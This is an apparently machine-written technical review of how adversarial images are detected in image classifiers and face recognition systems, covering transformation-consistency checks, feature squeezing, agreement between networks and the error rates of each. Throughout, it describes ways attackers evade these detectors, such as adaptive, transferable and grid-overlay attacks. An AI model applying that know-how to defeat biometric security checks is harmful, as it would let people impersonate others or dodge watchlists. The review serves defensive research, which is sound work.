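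They then used FGSM, the single-step gradient attack, to make an adversarial counterpart of each of 1,000 clean images, with a budget of 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 2.5 brightness steps. They used statistics from these pairs to set the thresholds, then tested the detector on another 2,000 unseen images.

| Transformation | Attacks caught | Missed-attack rate | False-alarm rate | Average accuracy |
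|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 79.3% | 20.7% | 3% | 88.15% |
| Shear | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 95.00% |
| Scaling | 85.3% | 14.7% | 0% | 92.65% |
| Shifting | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0% | 96.85% |

The paper's main figure of 96.85% averages the share of attacks that shifting caught and the share of clean images that passed. The missed-attack rate matters more for security, and at best about one attack in sixteen went undetected.

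Many of the images counted as attacks may not have fooled the classifier. FGSM reduced the classifier's accuracy by only about half at a budget of 0.05, so it probably left many predicted labels unchanged at 0.01. Mekala and colleagues do not give separate detection rates for the images that fooled the classifier.

### How the threshold works

For a shear of one degree, the confidence of clean images moved by 1.437 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.750. The threshold is therefore

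1.437 + 1.5 × 2.750 = 5.56 points

Adversarial images moved by an average of 31.9 points, nearly six times the threshold. The same calculation for the weakest setting of each transformation gives the following figures, in percentage points.

| Weakest setting | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | Threshold | Adversarial mean | A quarter of adversarial images moved less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
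| Rotation, 0.5° | 0.48 | 2.12 | 3.66 | 32.9 | 5.7 |
| Shear, 1° | 1.44 | 2.75 | 5.56 | 31.9 | 5.4 |
| Scaling, first step | 1.32 | 2.40 | 4.92 | 31.4 | 6.6 |
| Shifting, 5% | 2.33 | 6.01 | 11.35 | 37.3 | 4.9 |

The averages make the clean and adversarial images look further apart than they are. Under the weakest shear, more than a quarter of the adversarial images stayed below the threshold. The same is true of shifting, where the clean images varied more and so raised the threshold. Comparisons at other strengths can detect some of the adversarial images missed this way.

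The extra comparisons seem to add little for rotation. At least three quarters of the adversarial images in the first set exceeded the threshold when rotated by half a degree, and the full set of 60 comparisons caught 79.3% of unseen adversarial images.

A multiplier of 1.5 also sets a low threshold. If the changes were normally distributed, 6.7% of clean images would exceed it at any given strength. The changes are not normally distributed, because they cannot be negative and a few are much larger than the rest, so the mean and standard deviation alone do not determine the false-alarm rate.

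### What the "any of 60" rule does to false alarms

Each extra comparison gives the detector another chance to catch an attack and another chance to flag a clean image. If a single comparison wrongly fails with probability p, and N comparisons err independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 1% and N = 60, this comes to 45%. A detector whose comparisons each wrongly flag 1% of clean images would therefore flag nearly half of all clean images. To hold the overall rate to 1%, each comparison could wrongly flag only about one clean image in 6,000.

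In practice the errors are not independent. A picture rotated by 10° is almost identical to the same picture rotated by 10.5°, so a clean image that fails one comparison will often fail its neighbours too. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 1%, if the errors overlapped completely, to 60%, if they never overlapped. The formula does not determine where a real detector falls in this range, so the tester has to measure the whole rule's error rate on clean images.

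A single threshold for the whole rule would avoid the problem. For each clean image, the tester would compute how many standard deviations each change lies above its mean and keep the largest of the 60 values. The tester would then choose a threshold that only 1% of clean images exceed. This threshold would replace the 1.5 in the rule and would already account for the overlap between comparisons.

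### Do the clean results add up?

Mekala and colleagues report that every unseen clean image passed all 60 comparisons for shear, scaling and shifting. This is surprising given their own statistics. Among the 1,000 clean images used to set the shear threshold, the largest change at one degree was 27.4 points, about five times the threshold of 5.56, so the detector would have flagged that image on the first of its 60 comparisons. The largest changes in clean images also exceeded the thresholds for scaling (12.1 points against 4.9), shifting (74.8 against 11.35) and rotation (55.5 against 3.66).

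The single change of 27.4 points accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the shear data, so other clean images must also have changed a lot. The published mean, standard deviation, quartiles and maximum can all be correct only if at least four of the 1,000 images exceeded the threshold, and the true number was probably higher. If half of the 2,000 unseen images were clean, the first comparison alone would probably raise several false alarms among them, and the other 59 comparisons could add more.

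The unseen images may have been easier, or the program may have differed from the published rule. There are other signs of careless reporting. For rotation, the reported median change (0.231) is higher than the 75th percentile (0.206), which is impossible. The stated shifts go up to 123% of the picture's width. Unless the software fills the gap by wrapping or mirroring the picture, none of the original remains in the frame from the 49th step onwards, so the last twelve comparisons could not help detect a perturbation. The false-alarm rates of zero therefore need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

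The paper also misreads its detection rates as confidence in a verdict. Under its rule for rotation, an image that fails is adversarial "with 79.3% confidence", and one that passes is clean with 97% confidence. But 79.3% is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags. The share of flagged images that are adversarial is a different quantity, and it depends on how common attacks are. If a is the share of adversarial images among all inputs, c the share of attacks caught and f the false-alarm rate, then

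P(adversarial, given a flag) = a · c / (a · c + (1 − a) · f)

Rotation catches 79.3% of adversarial images (c) and wrongly flags 3% of clean ones (f). A flagged image therefore has a 96% chance of being adversarial if half of all images are, but only a 2.6% chance if one in a thousand is. For shear, the paper reports 100% confidence that a passed image is clean, even though one attack in ten passes. If half the images were adversarial, only 91% of passed images would be clean. In the intended use, the system would discard a flagged image and warn the ship's commander of a possible compromise. If attacks were as rare as one in a thousand images, nearly all the warnings triggered by rotation would be false.

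### Ordinary images are less stable than they look

The detector relies on a small rotation or shift barely affecting a clean image. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested this with one-pixel shifts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Shifting the crop taken from each photograph changed the top label for 5% to 14% of images, depending on the network. When they instead shrank each photograph and shifted it on a black background, the figure reached almost 30% for one network.

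They trace part of the instability to subsampling, in which a network keeps only some of the values a layer computes, such as every second one. A shift of one pixel can move a strong response from a position the network keeps to one it discards. Training on shifted copies helps only with pictures that resemble the training images.

Newer networks still have this weakness. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports results for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. A random shift changed its label for 8.6% of ImageNet images, compared with 0.5% for a version redesigned to avoid the subsampling problem. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found that a two-degree rotation changed the label of 3.6% to 9.8% of clean images in three collections of natural photographs.

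*Lost in Translation* (2024) tested a task that resembles face search, in which a network looks for the stored image most similar to a given one. With DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision network, a one-pixel shift changed the image found more than 15% of the time. This rate does not carry over to faces, because aligned face crops vary much less than general photographs, but it shows why a tester has to measure how often each network's result changes when a clean image is transformed.

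Mekala's thresholds rise with this instability, because unstable clean images raise both the mean and the standard deviation. Higher thresholds miss more attacks, since a perturbation can move the confidence further without being flagged.

Clean images that the classifier gets wrong are a particular source of false alarms. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, compared a classifier's outputs for a picture and its mirror image. The outputs differed least for correctly classified images, more for misclassified clean images, and most for adversarial images. They therefore used large differences to reject both kinds of error. That suits a system that only has to decide whether to trust an answer, but a system that reports attacks needs further evidence of tampering.

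### Stronger attacks are harder to catch

Mekala and colleagues tested only FGSM. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, tested the same four transformations on an ImageNet classifier against three attacks: FGSM; the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label; and the basic iterative method, which repeats the FGSM step and is closely related to PGD. Their detector made one transformed copy of each image and measured how much the probabilities changed across all labels. The ranges below cover the four to six strengths they tried for each transformation.

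| Transformation | Carlini–Wagner caught | FGSM caught | Iterated FGSM caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 88–96% | 74–83% | 52–79% | 10–27% |
| Shear | 93–98% | 73–80% | 26–71% | 15–28% |
| Scaling | 100% | 70–75% | 8–22% | 11–13% |
| Shifting | 98–100% | 67–78% | 32–44% | 7–12% |

Shifting was Mekala's best transformation, but in Liu's experiment it missed more than half of the iterated attacks at every strength. It also caught fewer FGSM attacks than in Mekala's experiment and falsely flagged 7% to 28% of clean images. The studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different classifiers, images and budgets, and Liu's detector made one comparison while Mekala's made 60.

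The ranking of the transformations also depends on the attack. Rotation was the weakest of the four in Mekala's study, and *Detecting Adversarial Examples by Input Transformations, Defense Perturbations, and Voting* (Nesti, Biondi and Buttazzo, 2021) also found it less effective than the other affine transformations. In Liu's experiment, however, rotation caught more of the iterated attacks than any other transformation. Stronger rotations caught the most but also caused the most false alarms.

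An inequality proved by Kalita and Singh helps to explain why some attacks are easier to catch. A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and picks the label with the highest. Let γ be the lead of the winning label over the runner-up, and let Δ be the list of changes that a transformation makes to the scores. For another label to win, it must gain at least γ on the current winner. Its gain is at most the size of the winner's change plus the size of its own, and the sum of two such numbers is never more than √2 times the length of the whole list. The label can therefore change only if

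γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂

The basic Carlini–Wagner attack stops soon after the wrong label takes the lead, so γ is small and a slight disturbance can reverse the result. An iterated attack keeps increasing the lead until its steps run out, so a much larger disturbance may leave the wrong label in place. This explanation fits a result in *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Image Transformation* (Tian, Yang and Cai, 2018). Among Carlini–Wagner images made with different required leads, those with the smallest lead lost their effect most readily under rotation.

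An attack can be detectable even when it gives the wrong label a wide lead. Kalita and Singh combined six mild changes, including a two-degree rotation, into one stability score and tested it on 14 networks under PGD. A randomly chosen attacked image scored as less stable than a randomly chosen clean one 83% of the time at a budget of 2 brightness steps and 73% of the time at 8. Guessing would give 50%. Low confidence was a much worse warning sign, at 37% and 2%, because the attack makes the classifier very sure of the wrong label. The transformed copies therefore add information that the original output lacks, but too little for a dependable detector by themselves.

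### An earlier detector that learned from examples

The year before Mekala's detector, Tian and colleagues built one that uses rotation and shifting. Mekala and colleagues cite it as the closest earlier work. Tian's detector makes 45 copies of each image by combining nine shifts (none, or one or two pixels up, down, left or right) with five rotation angles. The classifier scores each copy on ten labels. A small neural network, trained on clean and adversarial examples, uses all 450 scores to classify the image as clean or adversarial. Mekala's detector instead tracks the confidence in one label and compares it with thresholds set from clean images alone.

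Tian and colleagues used small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They excluded failed attacks, so their detection rate covers only images that fooled the classifier. They also excluded clean images that the classifier got wrong, which probably lowers the false-alarm rate, since Bahat and colleagues found such images less stable.

Tian and colleagues' detector caught nearly 99% of Carlini–Wagner attacks made without regard to the detector. It also caught between 96.7% and 99.4% of FGSM images and 99.9% of iterated FGSM images, though it was trained on neither. Liu's single comparison caught a far smaller share of iterated attacks, perhaps because Tian's 450 scores carry more information than one measure of change, or because Tian's pictures are simpler.

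Tian and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the detector. They joined the classifier and the detector into one network and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on it. The detector then caught almost none of the adversarial images, although the attacker needed a perturbation at least 31.5% larger. Bahat and colleagues regard this as a weakness of trained detectors in general, because an attacker can fool a second neural network in the same way as the first. To counter the attack, Tian and colleagues varied each rotation angle at random by up to five degrees, which raised the detection rate to around 70%. The rate fell back to zero when they gave the attacker the exact angles the detector would use.

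Mekala and colleagues compare their 96.85% with Tian's 70% and describe both as results for white-box attacks. But Mekala's attacker knew only the classifier, while Tian's also knew the detector. The 96.85% is also an average that includes clean images. The comparable figures are those for attackers unaware of the detector. Mekala's best transformation caught 93.7% of attacks and Tian's detector caught nearly 99%, though the two were tested on different images and against different attacks.

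## Applying the same check to face embeddings

The maritime detector built by Mekala and colleagues tracked the classifier's confidence in one label as the picture rotated or shifted. A face recogniser has no such confidence, because the people it has to recognise enrol after training. Measuring how far the embedding moves, or how much the scores and rankings computed from it change, is simpler than converting the similarity scores against everyone in the gallery into probabilities that add up to 1. With those probabilities, Alice's would fall whenever somebody who looks like her enrolled, even though neither her photograph nor the network had changed.

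### Three stability scores

Let x be the aligned crop under test, T(x) a slightly blurred or compressed copy, and r an enrolled photograph. A detector can compute:

- self-similarity: s(f(x), f(T(x)))
- match-score change: s(f(T(x)), f(r)) − s(f(x), f(r))
- identity change: whether top(T(x)) differs from top(x)

Here top(x) is the enrolled person with the highest score, or "no match" if no score reaches the match threshold.

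Computing self-similarity requires only the submitted image. Both impersonation and dodging attacks should lower it, because both move the embedding to a position it holds only while the perturbation is intact. A low value therefore suggests an attack but does not show which type.

The direction of the change in match score distinguishes impersonation from dodging. Blur that disrupts an impersonation attack lowers the score against the target, while blur that disrupts a dodging attack raises the score against the attacker's own enrolled photograph. A rise is more suspicious than a fall because blurring an unmanipulated photograph seldom makes it a better match for the person it shows, although smoothing a noisy one might.

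The difficulty is choosing r. At a passport gate, r comes from the identity the traveller claims, which for an impersonator has to be the target's. Someone evading a watchlist claims no identity, so the system would have to compare both x and T(x) with everyone on the list and check whether any score rises past the threshold.

The identity-change score applies to searches of this kind. When blur undoes an impersonation, the result changes from the target to the attacker or to "no match". When it undoes a dodging attack, the result changes from "no match" or a stranger to the attacker. Counting "no match" as a result prevents many false alarms, because an honest visitor who never enrolled scores low against everyone, and even a faint blur could otherwise change which stranger ranks first. However, the score ignores any movement in the embedding that leaves the same person ranked first.

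Self-similarity also limits how far a match score can move. Scale every embedding to length 1, so that cosine similarity becomes a dot product, and write u, u′ and v for the embeddings of x, T(x) and r. Then

|u′ · v − u · v| = |(u′ − u) · v| ≤ ‖u′ − u‖ = √(2 − 2 u · u′)

If an embedding's self-similarity is 0.995, none of its match scores can change by more than 0.1. At 0.93 the limit is 0.37, roughly the distance between a typical same-person score and the threshold in Mahmoudifar's system. Actual changes are usually much smaller, because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and most of the movement has little effect on any one comparison. However, an embedding can move a long way without changing its score against r.

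### A worked example

The values in this table are illustrative, not measured. They assume a match threshold of 0.227, as in Mahmoudifar's system. Alice is enrolled and Bob is not. The detector blurs the submitted crop and leaves Alice's enrolled embedding unchanged.

| Submitted image | Self-similarity | Score against Alice | Score after blur | Search result before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
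| Clean photograph of Alice | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.60 | Alice, Alice |
| Bob's photograph, altered to impersonate Alice | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.15 | Alice, no match |
| The same, with a larger perturbation budget | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.38 | Alice, Alice |
| Alice's photograph, altered for dodging | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.41 | no match, Alice |

Blur lowers Alice's genuine score by 0.01. It lowers Bob's first attempt by 0.16, to below the threshold, so the system no longer accepts him as Alice. Bob's stronger attempt loses 0.17 but still matches. A detector that checked only the search result would miss this stronger attempt, while one that flagged any score change larger than 0.1 would catch it.

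Measurements in Mahmoudifar's thesis indicate how often a wrong decision survives blur in a real system. Mahmoudifar tested several filters as defences, applying each to both photographs in every pair. On clean pairs, blur lowered the average same-person score only from 0.607 to 0.603 and changed only 1% of the 400 decisions. Under the strongest PGD attack, 264 of the 400 decisions were wrong without blur and 178 were wrong with it, so blur reversed at least 86 of the 264 successful attacks, or about a third. JPEG compression reversed at least 101, or 38%, and changed 0.5% of the clean decisions.

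A detector that flagged every changed decision would therefore have had a false-alarm rate of 1% or less, but it could have missed up to two thirds of the successful attacks. The attacker in this experiment did not account for the filters. The results on clean images may also be slightly better than they would be in practice, because many deployed systems store only the enrolled embedding and cannot blur the enrolled photograph to match.

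Blurring has little effect on some alterations because they do not depend on fine pixel values. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition whose most robust recogniser was a FaceNet model that blurred each image before computing its embedding. Dodging succeeded 14% of the time with SI-FGSM, a gradient attack designed to transfer between networks. It succeeded 71% of the time when the organisers drew a grid of black lines over the face, and 82% when they manipulated the most significant bits of the pixel values, which leaves visible artefacts. A face behind a grid may well have a stable embedding, since the grid is still there after blurring. A person would notice the lines, but an automated upload form may have no human reviewer.

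### Two detection pipelines for faces

Mekala and colleagues have built two metamorphic detectors for face recognition. In a paper for a workshop at the 2020 International Conference on Software Engineering, Mekala, Porter and Lindvall attacked FaceNet and several other networks, then used nonlinear transformations to detect the altered images. They reported an accuracy of up to 96%.

Nonlinear transformations are a sensible choice for faces because alignment cannot undo them as it does most rotations and shifts. The term is broad and includes median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and warps that bend straight lines.

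Mekala, Yerramreddy and Porter (2021) then learned the detection thresholds across several models and attacks, and reported an accuracy of about 90%. This detector is not necessarily worse than one with a reported accuracy of "up to 96%", because that figure is the best of a set of results, and a threshold that has to work for several models and attacks cannot be fitted to the quirks of one.

Accuracy alone does not determine either of the detector's error rates. If half the test images are adversarial, an accuracy of 96% means the missed-attack rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 8%, and an accuracy of 90% means they add up to 20%. A total of 8% could consist of 7% missed attacks and 1% false alarms, or the reverse. At a gate that handles 10,000 honest travellers a day, the first split would send 100 of them for a manual check and the second 700.

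### Self-similarity in a general image encoder

Sawai and Zhou (2026) measured self-similarity directly in *GapAttack*, though not on faces. They attacked ImageBind, a general-purpose network that places images, text and sounds in one embedding space. They used PGD, with a budget of 32 brightness steps, to alter 100 ordinary photographs until each image's embedding reached a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the embedding of a text naming a different object.

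They compared two versions of the attack. The alignment-only version only increases similarity to the text. GapAttack also controls where the embedding lies between the regions occupied by images and by other kinds of input, favouring the image side. The table gives the average self-similarity under six transformations.

| Transformation | Alignment-only attack | GapAttack | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
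| Blur | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Small affine change | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| Change of perspective | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Mirror image | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Colour change | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| JPEG compression | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Average of all six | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

Every transformation moved the attacked embeddings much further than the clean ones. Blur separated the two groups most and JPEG compression least. GapAttack's images were somewhat more stable than the other attack's, although Sawai and Zhou had not adapted either attack to the transformations, so an attacker can apparently gain some stability without aiming for it.

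The attack sometimes still worked after compression, even though compression moved the embeddings so far. When Sawai and Zhou passed the embeddings to a captioning program, GapAttack steered the caption towards the chosen object in up to 56% of cases before compression and up to 35% after. Self-similarity can therefore reveal an attack even when its final result survives the transformation, as with Bob's stronger attempt in the worked example.

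These averages do not provide error rates, because they do not show how many clean and attacked images have overlapping scores. The gap may also be a different size for faces. The attack's budget was about 25 times the largest that Mahmoudifar used, and the attack had to move an image's embedding towards that of a text, which normally lies in a separate region of the space. An impersonator only has to move one face's embedding to another's. Self-similarity under attack could therefore be higher for faces, and measuring it would require the same experiment on a face recognition network.

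### Agreement between networks

All three stability scores keep the network fixed and change the image. A detector can also keep the image fixed and change the network. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are two recognisers with match thresholds τ₁ and τ₂. They should reach the same decision about the same pair of photographs:

s(f₁(x), f₁(r)) ≥ τ₁ exactly when s(f₂(x), f₂(r)) ≥ τ₂

Software testers call this kind of comparison differential testing. It has to use decisions or rankings, because a number in one network's embedding has no particular relation to the number at the same position in a separately trained network's embedding. The check does not transform the image, so it can catch an altered image that is stable under blur if the alteration fools only one of the networks.

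The networks will sometimes disagree on images that nobody has tampered with, causing false alarms. If one network wrongly rejects 2% of same-person pairs and the other 3%, they will disagree on 1% to 5% of those pairs, depending on how many of their errors overlap. Every extra network also adds computing time for each image.

*Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested agreement between networks on images of whole bodies instead of faces. Person re-identification means finding other pictures of a pedestrian, usually from different cameras. Four networks each retrieved the 15 pictures most similar to a query. The four lists overlapped heavily for clean queries, but much less when the researchers altered a query to mislead one of the networks.

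The first method flagged any query for which too few pictures appeared on all four lists. It classified 91.7% of queries correctly in a test set that was half clean and half altered. A small neural network trained on the details of the overlap between the lists reached 94.9%. Accuracy rose to 98.5% when the detector also used the similarity of the retrieved pictures to the query and to one another.

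Agreement between networks accounts for only part of that result. The similarity measurements gave 95.2% with the attacked network alone. Adding a second network raised this to 97.8%, and the third and fourth together added 0.7 points. The attack in these tests also scattered the results instead of aiming for a chosen person, which makes it closer to dodging. An impersonation leads the attacked network to a consistent set of pictures of the target, so its results alone may look normal, and disagreement between networks would matter more.

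An attack that transfers to other networks removes the disagreement. Iterative attacks tend to overfit to the network that supplied the gradients, but attackers can reduce this overfitting. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) describes one method that resizes and pads the image at random before each step, and later methods that add noise, compression or geometric distortion.

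A second network therefore helps much more against some attacks than others. Tremoço and colleagues computed their gradient attacks on ArcFace, and only 6% to 20% of the impersonations fooled the winning FaceNet system with its blur. If ArcFace had been the deployed recogniser and had accepted them all, the FaceNet system would have exposed at least 80%. *Adv-TGD* uses an image generator to redraw parts of the face instead of adding pixel noise. When the attack used no gradients from the network under test, its images still passed as the target 85.9% of the time, averaged over four networks. If they also fool the three networks whose gradients were used, as intended, consulting the fourth would expose only about one attack in seven.

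Wang and colleagues had more success against an attacker with access to all their networks. The attacker tried to make every network retrieve the same wrong person, which worked for 211 of 3,368 queries, about 6%. The detector flagged 88.6% of those 211. The attacker's task was harder than in *Adv-TGD*, where the attacker has to raise a single score above a threshold on each network and may redraw much of the face to do it. The 6% is therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker could fool several face recognisers together.

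Wang and colleagues normally assume that the attacker does not know about the extra networks, which never return results to users. The attacker therefore cannot probe them directly. This secrecy offers little protection if the networks closely resemble the public models that attackers already use as surrogates.

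## Which image transformations separate clean from adversarial faces

In Sawai and Zhou's experiment, blur separated clean from attacked images best and JPEG compression worst. In Mahmoudifar's face recognition system, JPEG compression undid more attacks than blur did. These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different networks, budgets and measures, but they show that no transformation is best everywhere. A useful transformation strongly disrupts the perturbation while barely changing the face. How well it does this depends on whether the perturbation is fine or coarse, and whether it changes every pixel a little or a few pixels a lot.

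### What each transformation changes

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. It is a linear operation, so blurring an attacked face gives the blurred face plus the blurred perturbation:

B(x + δ) = B(x) + B(δ)

This lets us work out the two effects separately. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the strength of a pattern that repeats every p pixels by

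exp(−2π²σ² / p²)

A Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel keeps 0.7% of the strength of a pattern that repeats every 2 pixels, 29% for one that repeats every 4 pixels, and 93% for one that repeats every 16 pixels. The eyes and mouth span tens of pixels in a 160-pixel crop, so the face loses little. The blur also leaves a perturbation made of coarse patches mostly intact.

JPEG compression splits an image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the fine patterns most coarsely, so many of them drop to zero. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) studies perturbations that protect portraits from deepfake generators. It reports that attacks designed without accounting for compression put their energy mainly into the fine patterns, and that only 56.5% of that energy survives at quality 50 out of 100.

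Some identity systems compress face images to save storage. According to *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026), compression is then the last step before matching. Compressing such an image again at the same quality does little to help a detector, because the second pass barely changes the image, whether the face is clean or altered.

A median filter removes isolated extreme values and keeps edges sharp, so it suits attacks that change a few pixels drastically.

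Reducing the colour depth rounds each pixel value to one of a smaller number of levels. For values between 0 and 1 and a depth of i bits, the rule is

Q(x) = round((2ⁱ − 1) · x) / (2ⁱ − 1)

Rounding to 4 bits leaves 16 levels, spaced 17 ordinary brightness steps apart. This removes a perturbation of 1.3 steps at most pixels. But if pixel values are evenly spread, the perturbation pushes about 7.5% of them into the next level, and each of those changes by 17 steps. The average change is still 1.3 steps, now concentrated in a few pixels, and the network may still respond to it.

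Shrinking a picture and enlarging it again discards fine detail, as blur does, and also changes the positions at which the software samples it. A small shift mainly changes those positions. Mirroring keeps all the detail but reverses its layout. Bahat and colleagues tested three transformations on general photographs: mirroring, zooming in, and gamma correction, which changes brightness along a curve. All three exposed Carlini–Wagner attacks almost perfectly when the attacker did not know about the detector.

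### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) introduced comparing a network's outputs before and after simple filters of this kind. Meng and Chen independently had a similar idea, but trained a network to do the filtering. Xu and colleagues reasoned that an image file can represent far more distinct pictures than anyone needs to tell objects apart, and that an attacker can exploit this surplus. Their filters, which they call squeezers, merge many nearly identical pictures into one.

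Their detector works on classifiers. If g(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to its labels, the score for a squeezer Q is

‖g(x) − g(Q(x))‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute changes in probability. It runs from 0, when nothing changes, to 2, when the classifier moves from complete certainty in one label to complete certainty in another. With several squeezers, the detector keeps the largest score. The researchers set the threshold so that no more than 5% of clean training images exceeded it.

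| Images | Squeezers | Successful attacks caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1-bit colour, median filter | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 5-bit colour, median filter, non-local means | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 5-bit colour, median filter, non-local means | 85.9% | 8.3% |

Non-local means is a smoothing filter that averages similar patches from a wide area of the picture. Images of digits are an easy case because nearly all their pixels are close to black or white, so rounding each pixel to one or the other erases even a perturbation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Photographs of faces contain many shades in between.

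The detection rates are averages over nine to eleven attacks, and the rates for individual attacks vary widely. On ImageNet, the detector caught between 91% and 100% of the Carlini–Wagner attacks, but only 43% of FGSM and 64% of iterated FGSM attacks. On CIFAR-10, it caught 21% of FGSM attacks. The averages are also somewhat inflated because Xu and colleagues chose the combination of squeezers that worked best against these same attacks, although they set the thresholds using only clean images.

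Lowering the false-alarm rate also lowers the share of successful attacks caught. On CIFAR-10, reducing the false-alarm rate from 4.9% to 1.3% lowered that share from 84.5% to 61.9%. On the digits, going from 4.0% to 0.4% lowered it from 98.2% to 78.8%. An automated passport gate would need a false-alarm rate at the lower end of these ranges.

Stronger filtering did not help either. Reducing ImageNet photographs to 1-bit colour changed the output for clean images so much that the threshold had to rise to 1.994 out of a possible 2, and the detector caught 8% of attacks. It caught 75% at 3 bits and 61% at 5 bits. The best single squeezer, a 2 × 2 pixel median filter, caught 82%.

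### Removing a perturbation and detecting one

A system can also apply these filters to every picture, pass only the filtered version to the recogniser, and accept the result without comparing anything. Kilany and Mahfouz treat this as a separate class of defence, which they call perturbation removing.

Filtering removes an attack only if the system then gives the right answer, but it can reveal an attack whenever the output changes enough. If filtering replaces one wrong label with another, removal has failed, but the change is still evidence of an attack. Filtering can also remove an attack without revealing it. If Bob's similarity score against Alice falls from 0.24 to 0.21, across a match threshold of 0.227, the system correctly rejects him, but the change of 0.03 may be too small to raise an alarm.

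The two uses also have different drawbacks. In Xu and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the 2 × 2 median filter gave the right label for 68% of the attacked images but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 69.7% to 65.4%. A detector avoids that loss by keeping the label for the unfiltered picture, but it flags some clean images as adversarial.

Mahmoudifar tested how well filters remove adversarial perturbations from face images when the attacker does not account for the filters. The table gives the share of the 400 match decisions that were correct, for clean crops and for crops attacked at the largest budget.

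| Filter | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 99.5% | 66.5% | 59.3% |
| Gaussian blur, radius 1 | 99.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% |
| Median, 3 × 3 | 99.8% | 59.3% | 50.8% |
| 4-bit colour | 99.0% | 58.3% | 51.8% |

The clean score without a filter is 100% because the test included only pairs that the system had already judged correctly. Mahmoudifar concludes that JPEG compression is the best compromise. On clean crops, the filters differ by only one to four wrong decisions out of 400, too few to rank them. The differences are larger under attack. Under PGD, for example, 237 decisions were correct with JPEG compression and 203 with the median filter.

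The lower half of the ranking is consistent with how the filters work. PGD changes nearly every pixel slightly, so a median filter has few isolated values to remove. Rounding to 4 bits preserves the average perturbation.

These figures give a lower bound on the share of attacks a detector could catch by checking whether a filter changes the decision. The median filter must have reversed at least 25% of the successful PGD attacks and colour reduction at least 27%, compared with 38% for JPEG compression. For a detector that uses changes in the scores instead, the averages for clean pairs suggest that colour reduction would be the hardest filter to set a threshold for. It lowered the average same-person score from 0.607 to 0.598, while the median filter lowered it only to 0.606.

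### Why rotations and shifts must come after alignment

Mahmoudifar applied the filters to aligned crops. A short derivation shows that, for a rotation, a shift or a change of size, whether the test works depends on whether the transformation is applied before or after alignment.

Write q₁, …, q₅ for the positions of the five landmarks in the photograph and m₁, …, m₅ for their positions in the template. The front end chooses the similarity transform S that minimises

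‖S(q₁) − m₁‖² + … + ‖S(q₅) − m₅‖²

Suppose a detector first rotates, shifts or rescales the whole photograph with a similarity transform G. The landmarks move to G(q₁), …, G(q₅), and the front end now looks for the transform S′ that minimises

‖S′(G(q₁)) − m₁‖² + … + ‖S′(G(q₅)) − m₅‖²

Composing two similarity transforms or inverting one gives another similarity transform. Applying G and then S′ can therefore produce exactly the same results as S alone, and the best choice is S′ = S ∘ G⁻¹. The crop that reaches the network has then undergone S′ ∘ G = S, as if the detector had done nothing.

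In practice the cancellation is inexact, because the software samples the pixels twice and may place the landmarks slightly differently the second time. Any change in the embedding comes from the resampling or the landmark detector, so the test mostly measures the front end.

Alignment does not undo mirroring, because the similarity transform it uses cannot reflect an image. It does not undo filtering either, but the strength of a filter applied to the photograph depends on the size of the face. If the face is four times as large in the photograph as in the crop, a one-pixel blur in the photograph becomes a quarter-pixel blur in the crop. A perturbation that repeats every 4 crop pixels then keeps 93% of its strength, compared with 29% if the one-pixel blur is applied to the crop. Filtering the crop gives the same filter strength for every photograph.

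Tilting or shifting a crop after alignment may move the embedding of a clean face as well as an adversarial one, because the recogniser normally receives upright, centred faces. The changes therefore have to be small, and their thresholds have to be set using clean aligned crops.

### How much the front end alone can change

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues measured what happens when the attacker and the system crop the face differently. They altered 3,000 portraits of 300 people with three dodging attacks, each using one of seven face detectors, then ran the altered portraits through systems using each of the seven. The attacks targeted ArcFace and the systems also used ArcFace, so only the crop differed.

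When the attacker and the target system used the same face detector, 99% to 100% of attacks succeeded. With different detectors, the success rate fell by as much as 78 percentage points, to 22%. MTCNN, YOLOv8 and RetinaFace produce similar crops, and swapping one of these for another lowered the success rate by at most two points.

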